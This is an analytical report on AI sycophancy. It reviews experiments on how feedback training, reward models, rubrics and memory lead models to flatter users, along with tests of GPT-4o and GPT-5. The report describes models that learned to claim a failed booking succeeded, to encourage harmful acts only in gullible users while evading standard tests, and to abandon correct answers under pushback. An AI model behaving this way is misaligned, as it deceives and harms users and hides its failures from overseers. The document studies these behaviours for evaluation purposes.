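Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of a rater's choice, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, but training can amplify an effect of that size. If a reward model exactly reproduced a preference of 56 to 44, its scores for the two kinds of answer would differ by the log-odds, 0.24. At a β of 0.1, training would then multiply the odds of the favored kind over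 the other by about 11.

Results with a real reward model were more mixed. Sharma and colleagues used one that had learned partly from these choices and had helped train Claude 2. When they had an older model write up to 32 answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the selected answers less often adopted a user's wrong guess or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, such as attributing a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same reward model, the poem mistakes became more common, as did feedback slanted toward the user's stated opinion of an argument.

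They also tested the reward model on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they wrote a bare correction, generated a correction with an explanation, and generated a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The reward model scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood scored higher almost half the time. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

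The falsehoods were unusually convincing because the researchers had picked each from 4,096 attempts. The experiment therefore shows how reliable approval is when flattery is skillful, not how often ordinary flattery is preferred to a correction. It also suggests that a well-explained correction can win approval.

The raters in this test had no attachment to the misconceptions, unlike a ChatGPT user who rates a correction of their own belief. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might therefore favor agreement more strongly than these raters did, but Sharma and colleagues did not test that.

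Not all sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began, and the researchers took this as a sign that earlier training had contributed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of openly available models from five families, saved at different stages of training. Models trained only on bulk text rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, while every post-trained version did so to some extent. This suggests that post-training contributes to sycophancy, but because post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning, the comparison does not isolate the effect of human approval.

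### Training a model on simulated thumbs

A closer parallel to OpenAI's thumbs reward appeared five months before the update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used KTO, a method designed for the kind of unpaired ratings Lambert had in mind, and it worked within a few rounds.

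The users were simulated by other language models. In each round, the trained model talked to them, they rated its answers, and the researchers trained it on the most clearly positive and negative conversations. There were four kinds of conversation:

- In the therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them.
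- In the booking conversations, the model's booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- Other users were undecided about a risky step, such as trying smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead had a good experience and rated it more highly.
- Users with political opinions liked agreement, and the model learned to agree with even the most extreme views.

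The starting model had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these situations. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, developed the same problems.

Most real users would not reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a group of users in which only a small minority did. Background descriptions made this minority seem gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the other users seem independent. Even when the susceptible users were just 2 percent of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Any cue that distinguished the two groups was enough to produce this effect, even if it did not describe anyone as gullible.

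Two percent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would be 10 million people. Nobody knows the real share of susceptible users, and it surely varies by subject. In an A/B test, harm to such a small group would barely affect the average. ChatGPT's memory can also supply the kind of background that the model in this experiment used to tell users apart. Hired raters reveal much less about themselves, so training on their ratings gives the model less opportunity to treat susceptible people differently.

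The usual remedies did not work well either. Adding standard safety data had little effect on the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

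Standard sycophancy tests also largely missed the problem. Scores often barely changed after training on the simulated ratings, and they did not change at all when 2 percent of users were susceptible. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations after the rollback, but a model like this one could pass a test made up of fixed questions from unremarkable users. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations from the training data itself, which only the company training the model can do.

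The April update, HH, flattered so many people so openly that users noticed within a weekend, but the model in the 2 percent experiment would have seemed fine to almost everyone. The experiment is therefore a better guide to what training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data could do unnoticed than to what made HH notorious.

Its main weakness is that the researchers simulated the users and instructed them to reward bad behavior. The experiment shows that a model will find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common they are. The researchers considered a trial with real people too expensive and, given the subjects involved, possibly unethical. Meta's experiment with hearts had real users and produced a milder result, in which the assistant became bubblier and less helpful.

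### Tracing agreement through data, judges and memory

Sharma and colleagues counted any agreement with the user's beliefs, including appropriate agreement with users who were right. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, tries to isolate inappropriate agreement by counting only cases where a user's claim calls for a correction, a qualification or some resistance. A language model graded the answers, and its judgments matched the majority of three human judges in 92 percent of the 299 examples checked. The researchers used this measure to look for pressure toward agreement in human choices, automated scoring and information about the user.

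Their review of human choices weakens the simplest explanation of sycophancy, that people reward flattery and models learn it. In hh-rlhf, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, raters favored the more agreeable answer by 14.5 percentage points when the user had made a valid factual claim, but by only 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or personal claim. Much of the apparent preference for agreement was therefore a preference for correct answers. The two answers were equally agreeable in 40 percent of hh-rlhf comparisons and in 70 percent of those in Community Alignment, the dataset with raters in five countries, so raters often could not favor the more agreeable one.

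Chatbot Arena is the exception. It is also the dataset most like ChatGPT's side-by-side choices, because its voters judge answers to their own prompts. Their preference for agreement was strongest on invalid moral and personal claims. It also doubled from about 8 points when the stakes for the user were low to 16 when they were high. In hh-rlhf, where crowdworkers only played the user, it fell from 12.5 points at low stakes to 3 at high stakes. This fits Schulman's suspicion that people judge answers to their own questions differently, but doesn't prove it, since the datasets also differ in their subjects and instructions, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyzed the human choices without training a model on them.

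A model can also learn to flatter without any human clicks. Many companies now have a language model score answers against written criteria, called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 well-meant values that might go wrong in this process, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

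The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using rubrics that each emphasized one value or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9 percent of test questions, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained on the opposites. The gap grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3 after 1,000. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 6 points.

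Three points is a small effect, especially since the researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble. Twenty values chosen at random had no consistent effect. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a written behavior policy is a safe alternative to user metrics. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model must not flatter users, but it should also be engaging and reinforce positive behavior, and someone has to turn these instructions into scores. A careless rubric for warmth could reward the same answers that users reward with a thumbs-up.

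Information about the user had a larger effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-4o, 3,298 messages designed to get them to agree with an invented person. Adding a paragraph about that person just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 21 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, so the models were responding to personal information that fitted the message, not just to extra text.

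The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. When that conversation was about science and mathematics, the increase over the baseline was 2.4 points. A long personal conversation without any profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when the conversation came from a different invented person.

OpenAI had said cautiously that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Mowshowitz had expected a broader effect, and these results support him because they point in the same direction across 14 models. However, the invented people had clearer opinions than most real users, and every message was relevant to their profile, so the researchers think the figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary use. Unlike a thumbs reward, memory can make a finished model more agreeable to one person without further training, and deleting the stored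 profile removes that influence at once.

The user's apparent openness to criticism mattered even more than the profile. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages from people who seemed closed to criticism and 14 percent of messages from people who invited it. The users who most need an objection may therefore be the least likely to get one, and they are also unlikely to give it a thumbs-up.

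### How approval from a chatbot affects people in conflicts

Those experiments measured what models learn or say, but not whether people like the result or how it affects them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined both questions in two experiments with 1,604 people. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes a third experiment and a total of 2,405 participants, all living in the United States.

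The researchers first showed that models often flatter people about their behavior. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose only posts where the forum had said yes. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. One poster had hung their trash on a tree because the park had no trash cans, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", according to The Decoder.

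In two of the experiments, participants imagined they had written such a post and read an answer that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. The approving answers came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, five months before the rollback. In the first experiment, half the participants got their answer in a warm, chatty tone and half in a neutral one. In the second, the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the answer.

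In the last, more realistic experiment, each participant discussed a past conflict from their own life with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to treat them as the opposite. The table gives the estimated effect of the approving answers compared with the disapproving ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

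| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

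Repairing the conflict meant apologizing, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's behavior. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received approval. Participants in the live chat also trusted the approving chatbot more, rating it 8 percent higher for competence and reliability and 9 percent higher for integrity.

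In every column of the table, users preferred the answers that made them less willing to make amends. Those answers also affected users' judgment more than their ratings. A company that collected only ratings would see a modest improvement in quality and would not know that its users had become considerably surer of themselves.

Whether the approval was harmful depends on who was right in the conflict. In the imagined conflicts, the Reddit forum had blamed the author, which gives at least a rough standard. In the live chats, the conflicts were deliberately ambiguous and nobody had judged them. Some participants had probably behaved well, and the disapproving chatbot would have misled them by pushing them toward an apology they didn't owe. The live result shows that a chatbot can sway people's view of their own conflicts, which is worrying, but it doesn't show that the approving chatbot gave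 worse advice.

The experiment also had no neutral condition. One would have been hard to write, since the researchers report that readers often took neutral answers as mild approval. But without it, the ratings may partly reflect dislike of a chatbot that condemns people. In April, OpenAI was comparing HH with GG, which was itself somewhat sycophantic rather than condemning, so users' preference might have been smaller than in the experiment. Even a small preference can be enough to win an A/B test, though.

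Cheng and colleagues have also had to defend the human judgments they compared the models with. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes an exchange of letters in Science in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argued that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, where they flatter too. Cheng and colleagues replied that they had found the same pattern with paid crowdworkers' judgments, and that a stranger with no stake in a dispute is one reasonable standard among several. Their reply is fair, because many people turn to a chatbot to hear from someone who isn't their friend. Meng's objection affects the claim that models flatter more than humans do, but not the experiments, which compared two kinds of answer.

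### Warmth without agreement

Meng also warned that making chatbots less sycophantic might make them seem less empathetic and less pleasant to use. But in the experiment that varied tone, a warm, personal style had no significant effect on participants' belief that they were right or on their willingness to repair the conflict. Whether the answer took their side did affect both. A chatbot could apparently tell someone warmly that they owe their sister an apology and be about as effective as one that said it coldly.

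This is the best experimental support for Joanne Jang's view that a model can disagree gracefully, and for the Model Spec's approved answers, which are friendly but contain a criticism. It also means that making a chatbot less friendly would not correct its flattery. Labeling did not help either in the experiment where participants were told who had written the answer. They rated advice labeled as AI-written lower and trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

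Warmth is harder to isolate in training than in an experiment. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite finished answers in a chattier style while keeping the content the same, and found that the warmer tone did no measurable harm to people's judgment of a conflict. A developer who rewards warmth during training cannot hold the content fixed in this way, so the model may also learn to agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 Nature paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

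### Novices who did not notice

People can easily recognize when a chatbot approves of their behavior in a quarrel, even if the approval is hard to resist, but they may not notice when it agrees with them about a technical problem. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two programs, each with four planted errors, using a different chatbot for each program. One error, for example, was training data that contained ten times as many cases of one kind as of the other.

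One chatbot supported whatever the student believed about the problem, while the other corrected mistaken beliefs. The researchers gave a separate language model the solutions and had it identify each student's misconceptions. Both chatbots received that information, and they behaved alike when the student had no misconceptions. If a student wrongly blamed a particular setting, the first chatbot would call this a good insight, while the second would say the problem was probably elsewhere.

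With the sycophantic chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent more time following unhelpful advice and produced significantly worse programs. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71 percent noticed no difference.

The study is small, and the better chatbot had help that ordinary assistants lack, because a second model with the answers had identified the student's mistakes for it. A less sycophantic ChatGPT would therefore probably produce a smaller improvement in performance. The ratings are more troubling, because the students didn't favor the chatbot that helped them, even though they had good reason to want working programs and less pride at stake than in a quarrel with a friend. An A/B test decided by thumbs data would therefore have found no difference between the two chatbots.

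### A month of conversations

In March 2025, a month before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published the results of a much longer experiment, a four-week trial with 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

People randomly assigned to personal conversations became slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice conversations seemed at first to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

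The best-remembered finding is that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This is a correlation. The researchers did not assign people to heavy use, so the chatbot may have made them lonelier, lonely people may have talked to it more, or both. The researchers did not vary flattery either, so the trial can't show how a month with HH would have affected users. But it gave OpenAI a reason, just before the update, to be careful about treating frequent use as a sign that users are doing well.

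### Approval as evidence of benefit

The experiments on people show two ways approval can fail as a measure. In the conflicts, users gave higher ratings to the answers that made them less willing to make amends, so a company that followed the ratings would move toward flattery. In the programming tasks, users rated the chatbots equally even though one performed better, so ratings would give a company no reason to prefer it. More data would help with neither problem. If users can't tell which chatbot is misleading them, ratings from a million of them are no more informative on that point than ratings from 24.

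User approval is a better guide to an answer's quality when people can check the answer and have no personal stake in it. Raters tended to choose the truth over polished falsehoods on easier misconceptions, and much of their preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. OpenAI has good reason to value thumbs data on a recipe conversion or a few lines of code, which users can easily check. Ratings are less reliable when users give them before seeing the consequences of an answer. The simulated traveler who gave a thumbs-up for a booking that didn't exist would have rated it differently after discovering the error at the airport.

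No experiment has followed real people through the whole process, from their clicks through training to the trained model's effect on their lives. Williams and colleagues trained on feedback, but their users were simulated. Cheng and colleagues measured effects on real people, but they produced the flattery by selecting answers or writing instructions, and each participant saw only one answer or had one conversation. Han and colleagues at Meta included both training and real users, but they measured what people liked and how helpful the answers were, not whether people were better off.

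Return rate is the least tested of the three user metrics. Participants in the conflict experiments said they would be more likely to use the approving chatbot again, but nobody checked whether they did. The employees who told the Times that HH brought people back more often were describing actual behavior, but they published no number. Together, the two accounts make it plausible that flattery raises the return rate, but neither shows by how much.

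OpenAI was in a better position than any of these researchers to find out whether the new version was good for people. Its A/B test had already divided real users between HH and an older version, which is the difficult part of such an experiment. A few weeks later, the company could have asked users in both groups who had sought advice about a job, a relationship or their health how things had turned out, and compared their answers. This would have delayed the launch until the answers came in.

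## Tests of GPT-4o and the models that followed

Testers can measure how much a finished model flatters users by sending it a fixed set of messages and scoring the answers. This is quicker than finding out whether a chatbot has been good for people, which means following them for weeks. Researchers have concentrated on three kinds of sycophantic failure: giving up a correct answer when the user objects, approving of conduct that most people would condemn, and feeding a delusion over a long conversation.

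### How the tests work

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested whether models abandon correct answers. The models read hotel reviews and judged whether each writer had really stayed at the hotel. If a model correctly judged a review to be genuine, the next message began "I think you're wrong", claimed that the review was deceptive and asked the model to reconsider. That message contained no evidence, so a model that switched was giving in to the objection alone.

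The way users challenge a model affects how often it gives in. SycEval, a Stanford study described in the United Nations University's *How Sycophancy Shapes the Reliability of Large Language Models*, challenged GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Models gave in more often when users rebutted an expected objection in advance than when they argued after the answer, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. A company could therefore make its model look firmer by testing it with milder challenges.

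A test of whether a model endorses bad conduct needs a human verdict for comparison. The Mountain View Voice reported that, in the case of the park visitor who left trash hanging on a tree, Reddit users favored the reply that the lack of trash cans "is not an oversight", because visitors should take their trash home. A model passes if its reply makes the same point, even if the wording is kinder.

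Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 models with people on more than 3,000 requests for advice. The models approved of the advice-seeker's actions 86 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for a control group of over 800 people, according to *Are you the asshole?*, a news report on the study. Even the most critical model approved 77 percent of the time. People can be too harsh, so 39 percent isn't the correct approval rate, but harshness would hardly explain a gap of 47 points.

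Counting how often a model agrees with users would miss some of this flattery. A user who writes "I think I did something wrong" may hope to hear the opposite. Cheng and colleagues point out that a model that answers "No, you did not do anything wrong" contradicts the user's words while telling them what they want to hear.

Delusions are harder to test because they can build up over many messages. After the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, and it replied that there is no evidence that any human is a literal deity (CNN, 2025). The answer was sensible, but she had asked a single question and didn't believe she was a god.

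OpenAI now uses a more demanding method, described in its system card for GPT-5.1 (the safety testing report it publishes with a major model). The test uses very long conversations in which past models behaved badly. In an invented example, a user spends 40 messages explaining a new theory of numbers, and an older model calls it historic. The tester gives the whole conversation to the new model and scores its answer to the next message, in which the user plans to quit their job. A good answer has to contradict what looks like the model's own earlier opinion. The test measures whether the new model can recover from a bad conversation, but because an older model wrote the earlier answers, it can't show whether the new model would have behaved badly from the start.

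Measuring sycophancy also requires deciding which answers count as sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to sort answers into seven types, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. One type, omission, would cover a reply that praises a haiku without mentioning the problem with its syllables. Strongly challenging a valid claim is also a mistake, but it doesn't count toward their rate of inappropriate agreement, so a developer who tracked only that rate could lower it by making the model disagree too often.

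### Whether an existing test would have caught HH

Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, three years before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update HH without one. Georgetown Law links to Anthropic's public dataset and another that outsiders can use, and contrasts them with the undisclosed benchmarks OpenAI uses for its releases.

It is less clear that the 2022 test would have stopped the launch. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, published on 8 May 2025, Adler wondered what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. He had once led the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, such as persuading people how to vote.

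Many published tests check whether a model shifts its answers toward opinions the user has stated, for example about politics or philosophy. HH's most notorious answers praised business plans and personal decisions, which a model can do without changing its position on any political question. A test built around bad business plans and reckless decisions would probably have detected HH's sycophancy, but someone at OpenAI would have had to think of those subjects beforehand.

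### The missing measurements of HH

No outsider appears to have published a systematic test of HH. Most people did not learn that there was a reason to test it until the weekend before OpenAI withdrew it. Adler published his post nine days after the rollback ended, so he could test only the version OpenAI had restored.

The closest thing to an outside measurement is an anecdote from Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture. In a message that *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reprints, he said that when the update arrived, he began receiving at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" by email as usual. He called this "purely anecdotal," but it is still interesting because the senders were not trying to show that ChatGPT flattered them. However, he published no count, and people who write to one well-known AI commentator are an unusual sample.

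Without a systematic test, nobody outside OpenAI can say how often HH flattered people or how much worse it was than GG. In July 2025, Georgetown Law still listed as unanswered the questions of how HH had scored on OpenAI's own benchmarks and how its scores compared with those of earlier models.

Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's newer tests would have stopped HH. If OpenAI has kept the model, it could find out in a day by running HH through its current tests, but it has not published such a result.

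Long conversations remained a problem after OpenAI withdrew HH in April 2025. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent 21 days that May talking with ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a form of mathematics that could take down the internet. Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, reports that the case caught Adler's attention and he analyzed it. One case that drew attention because it went badly can't show how common such conversations were, but it does show that ChatGPT could still sustain a delusion for three weeks without HH.

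### Results for GPT-5 and its successors

OpenAI published its first sycophancy scores in August 2025, in the *GPT-5 System Card*. The scores cover gpt-5-main, a fast model that answers most questions, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before answering. In October, the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported on an update meant to help people in distress.

Several outside groups tested the new models too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, and another by the MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on the four-week trial. Digital Trends, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October 2026, reports newer OpenAI figures and two more outside studies, one involving researchers from City University of New York and King's College London and the other by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab.

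| Model | Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | OpenAI | Fixed messages likely to provoke flattery | 0.052, against 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better) |
| gpt-5-thinking | OpenAI | The same messages | 0.040 |
| gpt-5-main | OpenAI | Random sample of answers in early A/B tests | Sycophancy 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users, 75% for paying users |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | OpenAI | Answers to people in distress | 65–80% fewer answers that fell short |
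| Newer models, not named | OpenAI | Long simulated conversations about self-harm | About 99% of answers followed policy, against 86% for an earlier model |
| GPT-5 | Stanford and Common Sense Media | Mental health conversations | Better than GPT-4o at detecting problems, but missed harmful patterns in long conversations |
| GPT-5 | MIT lab | Simulated mental health crises | Significantly better, but weak when users felt addicted to chatbots |
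| GPT-5.2 | City University of New York and King's College London | Safety performance | Substantially better than GPT-4o |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Transluce | Possible delusions and unhealthy dependence | Less likely to reinforce or encourage them |

The fall from 0.145 to 0.052 is a 64 percent reduction, close to the 69 percent reduction OpenAI measured in live conversations. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods differ. But OpenAI did not explain what a score of 0.145 means, and it gave the live result only as a relative change. A 69 percent fall would leave about three sycophantic answers in a hundred if the earlier rate was one in ten, or about three in a thousand if it was one in a hundred.

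The baseline was the most recent GPT-4o, which OpenAI had been trying to improve since the rollback, so the results don't show how GPT-5 compares with HH. They also don't fully test whether the repairs to GPT-4o worked, because OpenAI published no scores for successive versions of that model.

OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, using conversations representative of real use. It scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. This is a sensible remedy, but it weakens the test if OpenAI scored the finished model in a similar way, because GPT-5 may have learned to avoid either flattery in general or only the kinds that the scoring method detects. OpenAI did not say whether the two methods differed. Thumbs data had the same weakness when OpenAI used it both as a reward and in A/B tests.

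The October tests compared the 15 August version of GPT-5 Instant with the one released on 3 October, using language models to grade the answers. Another weakness is that OpenAI built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly, which can make a new version look better than it is. OpenAI warned that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Suppose two versions are equally good, and each independently fails on a random fifth of conversations. On a test made only of conversations that the older version failed, the older one would score zero and the newer one about 80 percent.

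The outside studies are more persuasive because the people running them had no product to defend, although the MIT lab was a former partner of OpenAI. All four reached the same broad conclusion. Digital Trends reports only the direction of the result for the two most recent, so its account doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol improved on GPT-5.2.

Dr. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, praised GPT-5's advice as specific to the user's symptoms, but said the model couldn't pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. OpenAI's 2026 figure of 99 percent, which comes from extended conversations, partly supports this claim.

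Yet a failure rate of 1 percent per answer adds up over a long conversation. If failures were independent, a conversation with 50 answers would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one. At the earlier model's rate of 14 percent, a failure would be nearly certain. In practice failures probably cluster, so fewer conversations would be affected, but those would go wrong repeatedly. The figure also measures compliance with OpenAI's policy on self-harm, and a model could follow that policy fully and still flatter users about other things, such as their short stories.

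### Flattery during longer tasks

People increasingly use models as agents, which carry out a task in several steps and take corrections along the way. A coding agent might revise a program a dozen times, and each correction gives it another chance to accept a user's mistake.

Jittham tried to measure this with 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half invented, and six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The model answered once in one condition, while in others the user asked "Are you sure?", contradicted its answer, or had it list reasons on both sides before deciding again. The models changed between 4 and 11 percent of their answers after the neutral question alone, and between 15.5 and 34 percent after contradiction.

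The two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3, were right on only 56 and 73.5 percent of reviews when they answered once. When a user objected, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 13 and 18 percent of all reviews, which is nearly a quarter of each model's correct answers. Despite its ability to reason at length, o3 abandoned correct answers at about the same rate as GPT-4.1.

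Some of Jittham's numbers are inconsistent. After the user contradicted them, the six models changed 19.4 percent of all their judgments from right to wrong and 6.1 percent from wrong to right. Accuracy should have fallen by about 13 points, but the paper reports a fall of 6.3. Jittham also treats a growing tendency to call reviews genuine as growing agreement with the user, even though a user who contradicts a model's verdict of "genuine" is arguing that the review is fake.

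The task also represents most work poorly. People do only slightly better than chance at it, so a model that changes its answer may have been guessing. The experiment is decent evidence that a bare objection can change a model's answer, but weak evidence of how much flattery builds up in a real agent. It doesn't include GPT-4o or GPT-5, and OpenAI's published sycophancy scores don't include separate results for agents.

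### How far the improvement extends

In ordinary conversation, GPT-5 probably flatters people less than the last version of GPT-4o did. The best evidence is OpenAI's live measurement, because it sampled answers to whatever users asked. Based on the outside studies, later models probably also support delusions less often. Neither result covers every kind of sycophancy, and testers have looked most closely at the kinds that had already embarrassed OpenAI.

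*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, welcomes the reduction in blatant flattery but warns that training against it may eventually produce flattery that users don't notice. Nothing published about GPT-5 shows that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect. Most of the students who fixed programs with a sycophantic chatbot noticed no difference between it and the candid one, and a grader looking for gushing praise might also miss subtler flattery.

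An average can also hide large differences between topics. Anthropic found unusually high rates of sycophancy in Claude's conversations about spirituality and relationships, as Willison noted. OpenAI breaks down its figures for live traffic by free and paying users, but not by topic.

The same problem applies to vulnerable users. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This group is so small that overall sycophancy could have fallen by about 70 percent even if GPT-5 had flattered them as much as GPT-4o did. The separate tests for delusions are therefore more informative about this group than the live measurement.

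After the rollback, Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI tests for particular faults rather than for worrying behavior in general. OpenAI has since added a test for sycophancy. It has published less about faults that might replace flattery, such as disagreeing with users who are right.

Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require behavioral audits that measure a model's sycophancy before release, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. An auditor with access to OpenAI's stored models could also run the same conversations through HH, GG and every default model since. The conversations would need to cover topics that OpenAI had not used in training, and the test should count unjustified criticism as well as unjustified praise.

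## Later choices between user approval and behavior policy

In the ten months after the rollback, OpenAI had to choose several more times between a ChatGPT that users liked and one that better fitted its own policy. These choices are useful evidence because the company could no longer say it had overlooked sycophancy. It had seen the effects of an update that rewarded a model for pleasing people, and by August 2025 it was testing for sycophancy.

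### GPT-4o's removal and return

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-5 was closer to the Model Spec because OpenAI had trained it to flatter less. The company called it "less effusively agreeable", according to a December article by Schechner and colleagues, reprinted on Low's blog.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the complaints that soon filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some people had lost a model their work depended on, or suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper models. Others felt they had lost a friend. One wrote, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression with a "warmth and understanding that felt... human".

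On Sunday, Altman gave in and announced that GPT-4o would return. He wrote that suddenly removing models people used in their work had been a mistake. Paying subscribers could select GPT-4o again, while everyone else stayed on GPT-5. No published account describes what OpenAI's safety staff advised.

This compromise kept the less flattering model as the default, and free users had no alternative to it. For paying users, the compromise is harder to reconcile with the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy. The Model Spec allows users to explicitly ask for flattery, but choosing GPT-4o from a menu is not such a request. Someone might choose it because it writes good product descriptions and get the flattery as well.

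The backlash also doesn't show how many people wanted to be flattered. Altman responded partly by promising higher limits on GPT-5's slower reasoning mode and a label showing which model had replied, neither of which is related to sycophancy.

Some users defended their attachment to GPT-4o. In a Reddit session with Altman, one argued that OpenAI should take these strong bonds "as a measure of success". OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, led a team that looked for such bonds as a possible sign of trouble. After GPT-5's release, the team found "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" in 0.15 percent of users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people.

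### The Model Behavior team joins post-training

OpenAI also reorganized the Model Behavior team, which had objected to HH, the withdrawn April version. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff the team would join the larger post-training group, because he wanted work on behavior to be closer to core model development. The Model Behavior team's roughly 14 researchers would report to Max Schwarzer, who led the post-training group. Joanne Jang left the team to start a new research group within OpenAI.

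The move could strengthen or weaken the team. In April, according to the Times, the testers judged HH only after it had won its A/B test. Inside the post-training group, they could object to a reward signal while engineers were still choosing it, which takes much less work than retraining a finished model. But they would also report to the person in charge of training the models they judge, so a tester who wanted to delay a launch would be asking their own boss to hold back the group's work.

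OpenAI promised in May 2025 to approve model behavior explicitly before each launch. It has not publicly said who gives this approval, or whether that person works in research, product or safety.

### The October growth target

OpenAI declared a "code orange" twice in 2025. The first, in the spring, was over the sycophancy crisis, and the company devoted more resources to understanding the problem. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared the second in October over growth. He told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described his message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

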